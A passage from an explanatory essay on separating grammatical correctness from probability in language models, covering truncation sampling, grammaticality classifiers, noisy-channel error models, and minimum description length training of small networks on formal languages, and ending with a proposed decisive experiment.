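But the trees don't separate correctness from likelihood. The network chooses its actions with softmax, so every string has at least one tree with a probability above zero, even if that tree is only a flat list of words. We can inspect the structure, but the model still gives each string only a probability. Training usually requires sentences parsed by linguists, and these are scarce. Calculating a string's probability also means adding up the probabilities of all its possible trees, and there are so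 many that researchers estimate the total from a sample.

### Cutting off improbable words

Instead of changing how a model is built, we could set its smallest probabilities to zero. Many programs already do this when they generate text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why it helps. They treat a language model's prediction as a mixture:

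P(word) = λ × P_true(word) + (1 − λ) × P_smooth(word)

P_true is the distribution that the training text came from. P_smooth spreads a little probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, so that an unexpected word doesn't cause infinite surprisal. The weight on P_true, λ, is close to 1. A word that has zero probability under P_true can therefore get only a small probability from P_smooth, so removing the smallest probabilities should roughly recover the true support.

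The cut-off matters. A common method, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of words that together have, say, 95% of the probability. GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name", so top-p keeps only "is" and rules out "My name was". Hewitt and colleagues instead keep every word with a probability above:

η = min(ε, √ε × e^(−h))

Here ε is a small number, such as 0.0009, and h is the entropy of the prediction, which is higher when many words could come next. The cut-off is therefore lower when the next word is hard to predict. In 294 comparisons, people judged which of two endings more plausibly came from the same document as a given opening. They chose the ending written with this method 53% of the time and the one written with top-p 40% of the time.

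Truncation checks each word separately, so it doesn't reject a sentence just because its total probability is low. But a long sentence has more chances to fail. If a model predicted perfectly and top-p removed 5% of the probability at every step, only about 36% of the 20-token sentences that people write would pass (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

A more basic problem is that the method is meant to recover what people write, including their errors. In the sentence about the little duck, the invented probabilities were 0.001 for "are" and 0.000001 for "destroys". With ε at 0.0009, the cut-off is never high enough to remove "are". It would remove "destroys" unless the next word were about as hard to predict as a random choice among 30,000 words. Truncation would therefore keep the error, which is more likely, and delete the correct word. Hewitt and colleagues designed the method to improve generated text,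 not to judge grammar, and they warn that it could stop models from mentioning rare names and topics.

### Training a separate judge

A classifier can score a sentence's grammar while the language model computes the sentence's probability. The classifier's scores, unlike the model's probabilities, don't have to add up to one across all sentences, so the classifier can give 0.99 to infinitely many of them.

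Alex Warstadt and colleagues released CoLA, the collection of sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, to train such classifiers. Their recurrent networks matched the labels better than scores based on probability did, but fell far short of people. Training on one type of error can also help detect others. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* reports that probes trained on BLiMP's specific violations could detect sentences with inserted, deleted or shuffled words.

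The main difficulty is getting the labels, because linguists have to supply them and the existing collections are small. Like a probe, a classifier may also learn to detect probability instead of correctness, unless its training examples include enough probable ungrammatical sentences and improbable grammatical ones. The labels may also teach the classifier something that the language model had not learned. That would mislead a researcher who wants to find out what an ordinary model has learned, but it helps someone building a model, because it makes the classifier better at judging correctness.

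### Modelling the errors

We could also keep the note that said which rule was for errors. Hu and colleagues explain string probability in terms of messages and slips, and their formula can serve as a plan for a model with three parts:

- a message model, which gives each message a probability
- a grammar, which turns each message into its correct wording
- an error model, which occasionally changes that wording

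Engineers call this arrangement a noisy channel because a clean signal passes through something that can corrupt it. Correctness depends only on the grammar, while likelihood depends on all three parts.

The five rules can stand in for the message model and the grammar. Suppose the error model can drop or repeat a word, and each particular slip has a probability of 0.001. "Dogs dogs sleep" could come from "dogs sleep" with a repeated word, or from "dogs dogs chase sleep" with a missing one:

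P(dogs dogs sleep) ≈ 0.001 × (0.375 + 0.094) ≈ 0.00047

This is more than the probability of a correct sentence with five nested clauses, which is about 0.00037. The model would still classify "dogs dogs sleep" as an error, because the grammar can't produce it. It could also suggest a correction. "Dogs sleep" accounts for 0.375 of the 0.469 in brackets, so there is an 80% chance that the writer meant that.

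This design separates correctness from likelihood most completely, but it is the furthest from a working language model. Roger Levy built a small version in 2008, combining a probabilistic grammar with a model of how readers misperceive words. Hu and colleagues did not build one. Nobody has a list of every message that English can express, and adding up all the ways to produce a string would take far too long without shortcuts.

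Learning the grammar and the error model from text is even harder. Suppose "are" follows "The key to the cabinets" 10% of the time. A grammar that allows both verbs can match this rate exactly with an error model that never confuses them. So can a grammar that allows only "is", with an error model that replaces it with "are" 10% of the time. Both pairs give every string the same probability, so we can't use average surprisal to choose between them. An obvious reason to prefer one would be that it gives a simpler account of the whole language.

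### Rewarding short descriptions

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, makes simplicity part of the objective. Imagine sending a corpus to someone as a string of bits, zeros and ones. You first send a hypothesis about the patterns in the corpus, then the corpus itself, using the hypothesis to shorten it. The best hypothesis makes the whole transmission as short as possible:

total length = |H| + |D:H|

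|H| is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis, which here is a neural network. |D:H| is the number of bits needed to describe the data with its help, and it equals the data's total surprisal, measured in bits. Ordinary training minimises only |D:H|. Katzir regards the full formula as one way of stating how science chooses the best explanation, and argues that language models "miss half the picture" because their training neglects |H|.

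In one of Abudy and colleagues' experiments, the data were 500 strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. Here are the lengths for two networks, one chosen by MDL and the other by surprisal alone:

| | Network | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by MDL | 139 bits | 1,529 bits | 1,668 bits |
| Chosen by surprisal alone | 430 bits | 1,488 bits | 1,918 bits |

The larger network saved 41 bits on the data by fitting chance patterns in the sample, such as a length that came up too often, but it needed 291 extra bits to do so. On new strings, its surprisal was 13% above the best possible, while the smaller network's was within 0.1% of it.

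Ordinary training can discourage complexity through L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of a network's weights, or L2, which penalises their squares. But a small weight can still be complex. MDL counts the bits needed to write each weight as a fraction, so 0.1, or 1/10, takes 13 bits, while 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57. L1 and L2 would both penalise 0.1 more because it is larger.

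### Networks that count exactly

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a genetic algorithm to train networks with MDL as the objective. The algorithm started with 125,000 random networks and, for 25,000 generations, copied the better ones with small changes and discarded the worse ones. They couldn't use gradient descent, the usual training method, which lowers the objective by adjusting weights in small steps. It needs an objective that changes smoothly, and |H| jumps when a weight changes even slightly.

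One task was to predict strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, a pattern like that of subjects and verbs in nested clauses.

The search with MDL produced a network with a single hidden unit that works as a counter, going up by one for each a and down by one for each b. During the a's, the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to another a and 0.3 to the first b, the same probabilities used to generate the strings. After the first b, it predicts only b's until the counter reaches zero and the string should end.

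Because the network is so small, Lan and colleagues could prove that it works for strings of any length. The proof allows a tiny error, since the network gives a probability of about 0.0000003 to ending a string too early. But the network never gives a correct next symbol a probability below about 0.3. Any cut-off between those two values would perfectly separate correct strings from incorrect ones, whatever their length. Truncation fails on English partly because no cut-off separates likely errors from unlikely correct words.

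The difference is even clearer for strings of matching brackets, where the network gets correctness exactly right but not likelihood. It gives a probability of exactly zero to a closing bracket with nothing to close, and to ending the string while a bracket is still open. It can do this because it doesn't use softmax. Its other probabilities are somewhat off. After ten unclosed brackets, for example, it gives another opening bracket a probability of 0.11, when the true figure is 0.3.

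To check that the objective was responsible, Lan and colleagues repeated the search for equal a's and b's with other objectives:

| What the search minimised | Hidden units | Connections | Surprisal per symbol on new strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size alone | 0 | 0 | 1.585 bits |
| Surprisal alone | 126 | 299 | Infinite |
| Surprisal with L1 | 6 | 23 | 0.553 bits |
| Surprisal with L2 | 6 | 33 | Infinite |
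| Surprisal and network size (MDL) | 1 | 7 | 0.258 bits |

The best possible figure is 0.258 bits. An infinite value means that a network gave zero probability to a symbol that did come next, so it rejected a correct string.

### Why ordinary training misses the exact solution

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested whether ordinary training of LSTMs would also find the counter with enough attempts. They built an LSTM by hand that counts correctly at any length. They then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings and chose the one that performed best on strings longer than those in training.

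The best LSTM was trained on strings with up to 21 a's and chosen using strings with 22 to 71. It worked up to 72. At 73, its count had drifted far enough that it began to accept strings with one b too few.

Fixing this would barely lower the average surprisal that training minimizes, because only about one in 200 billion strings from the source has 73 or more a's. The hand-built network and the best trained one had practically the same average surprisal on the training strings, 0.358. Another LSTM, which trained for longer, reached 0.357, making it the best of the three by the standard of ordinary training, but it was less accurate on long strings.

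L1 and L2 penalties make the problem worse. The hand-built network needs some large weights, such as 127, to stop its count from drifting. Before scaling, the L2 penalty for a weight of 127 is 16,129, while MDL needs only 19 bits to describe it. Lower scores are better, and with a light L2 penalty, the lowest score Lan and colleagues found was about 37,000 near the hand-built network and 42 near the best trained one. MDL reversed the order, with scores of about 3,900 and 5,900 respectively.

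They could search only small regions around each network, so elsewhere there may be a better solution under L1 or L2, or a faulty network that scores well under MDL. But they showed that a correct solution can exist while a worse one scores better on the usual objectives. More computing power would not fix this, because it would only minimise the wrong quantity more thoroughly.

### From counting to a miniature English

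Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six artificial languages. Each time, they put a correct network into the starting population and let the genetic algorithm change it. The table shows how far the final network's surprisal on new strings was from the best possible. A dagger means the network gave zero probability to a symbol that could correctly come next.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
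|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2%† | 11.4%† | 13.0%† |
| Equal a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2%† | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5%† | 10.7%† | 15.1%† |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1%† | 21.3%† | 12.5%† |
| Nested sums, such as ((1+1)+1) | −0.4% | 1.0%† | 1.4%† | 7.0%† |
| Miniature English | 2.0%† | 12.6%† | 21.0%† | 39.4%† |

MDL came closest to the best possible surprisal in every language. (The small negative value is possible because the test strings are only a sample of the language.) But in the language most like English, even the MDL network rejected something grammatical, as the dagger in the last row shows. For correctness, that error matters more than the 2% gap in surprisal. When the search could change only the network's weights, not its structure, MDL avoided the error and came within 0.8% of the best possible surprisal.

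These results show that MDL usually preserves a correct solution, but not that a search would find one. Lan and colleagues' 2021 search failed on strings with two kinds of bracket, where the network has to remember which kind to close next. Nested agreement poses the same problem, with singular and plural subjects in place of the two brackets. A correct network that Lan and colleagues built by hand had a total description length of 147,804 bits, shorter than the 148,497 bits of the best network the search found. The objective therefore favoured the correct network, even though the search didn't find it.

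### The limits of scale

None of the three studies applied MDL to a transformer. The networks that solved Lan and colleagues' other tasks had roughly ten units, and the hand-built network for two kinds of bracket had 23, while modern language models have billions of weights. Each of Abudy and colleagues' genetic searches used 252 processor cores for up to two days to learn languages with a handful of symbols. Scaling MDL up would require either much faster searches or a smooth substitute for |H| that gradient descent can use, and L1 and L2 show that such a substitute can fail.

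All the training strings in these experiments were also correct. If the data had contained errors, MDL might have added them to the grammar. Suppose that a rule for some error takes 50 bits to describe, and that each faulty sentence takes 20 bits to encode without the rule and 7 with it. The rule saves 13 bits per faulty sentence, so it shortens the total description once the data contain four of them. In a corpus of billions of words, MDL would favour learning every common error, just as ordinary training does.

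Minimum description length (MDL) might do better combined with a noisy channel. People drop words and match verbs to nearby nouns in all sorts of sentences. Describing each kind of slip once in the error model should take fewer bits than adding a faulty version of every construction to the grammar, so the shortest description would keep the grammar and the errors apart without any labels. This is only an argument, though, and it would fail for an error confined to one construction, because describing that error in the grammar would take about as many bits.

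### Is only a readout missing?

Ordinary training may already produce the distinction between correctness and likelihood, which would weaken the case for new designs. Probes give some evidence of this, since they can detect grammaticality in ordinary models even after training on examples where the ungrammatical sentence is more probable. If that signal is good enough, a builder could leave the model unchanged and add a readout, which needs only a few thousand weights. The system would then return both a probability and a grammaticality score for each sentence.

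*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* supports this view by comparing results across constructions. In nearly all of its 25 models, the probe was better than probability at picking the grammatical sentence in some BLiMP sets and worse in others. Some of what a model represents about grammar may therefore never affect its output. The study treats models' ability to represent the distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as settled, and argues that researchers should now ask which distinctions models learn and how robustly. It leaves open how a model comes to classify a sentence as grammatical or ungrammatical.

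Futrell and Mahowald also think that ordinary models can learn structure from strings. They cite work by Ahuja and colleagues in which networks trained on the same data learned a rule based on sentence structure instead of word order once the training objective was more realistic. They also cite two papers by Lan and colleagues as evidence that neural networks can in principle implement rich grammars. Lan and colleagues would agree that networks can represent such grammars, but their experiments suggest that the usual objectives lead training away from them.

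The opposing side doesn't rule out a readout either. In a footnote, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, which Katzir co-wrote, accepts that research on models' inner workings might eventually uncover a notion of correctness.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how exact a rule has to be. A readout that worked for every sentence people write would be enough for a grammar checker, even if it failed at 73 nested clauses. Abudy and colleagues object that following the right rule with some noise is different from following the wrong rule closely.

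### An experiment that could decide

An artificial corpus would make a fair test, because its designer would know which sentences were errors. The corpus could come from an expanded version of the miniature English, with more words and no discussion of grammar. An error process would drop a verb from 1% of sentences with one nested clause, 20% of those with two and 60% of those with three, the maximum. Sentences with three nested clauses would therefore be faulty more often than correct.

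Researchers would then train three systems on the same corpus: an ordinary transformer, a network trained with MDL, and a model with separate parts for grammar and errors. They would fit a readout to the transformer's and the MDL network's activations, using only other kinds of error, such as repeated words. Finally, they would test all three systems on complete and faulty sentences with one to ten nested clauses.

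| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The transformer's readout rejects missing verbs at every depth | Ordinary training is enough, and only a readout was missing |
| The transformer's readout works up to three clauses and then fails, while the MDL network's keeps working | The training objective needs to reward simplicity |
| Both readouts accept the missing verb where it is common, but the model with separate parts rejects it | The model needs an explicit account of errors |
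| All three accept the missing verb where it is common | The text alone is not enough, and the model needs labelled errors |

The 1% rate at the shallowest level is essential because if writers dropped the verb more often than they included it at every level, nothing in the corpus would show that the shorter form was the mistake. A learner can discover this only by working out the rule from simple sentences, where writers usually follow it, and applying it to deeper ones, where they usually don't.
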